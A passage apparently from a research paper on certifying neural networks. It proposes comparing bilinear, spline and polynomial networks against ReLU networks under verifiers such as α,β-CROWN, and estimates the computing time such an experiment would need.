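Recent papers on polynomial networks provide only part of this comparison. Alexandr and colleagues tested networks with activations t² and t³, and Albool and Shoukry compared two methods on Bernstein networks. Neither set of experiments included matching ReLU networks trained to the same accuracy.

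Adding bilinear and spline-based networks to the comparison could help show whether the number of pieces or the curvature makes certification harder. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear maps, so a verifier can bound it with the planes used for a product. A spline activation consists of polynomial pieces joined at fixed points called knots. Splitting at a knot separates two pieces, much as splitting a ReLU at zero does, but each piece can still be curved.

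The experiment would take a lot of computing but is feasible. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 instances from six ReLU networks, and 2,994 of them reached the 1,000-second limit. Those timeouts alone add up to about 35 days of computing. Using 1,000 test images per network instead of 10,000 would cut this to a few days but make the statistical errors larger.
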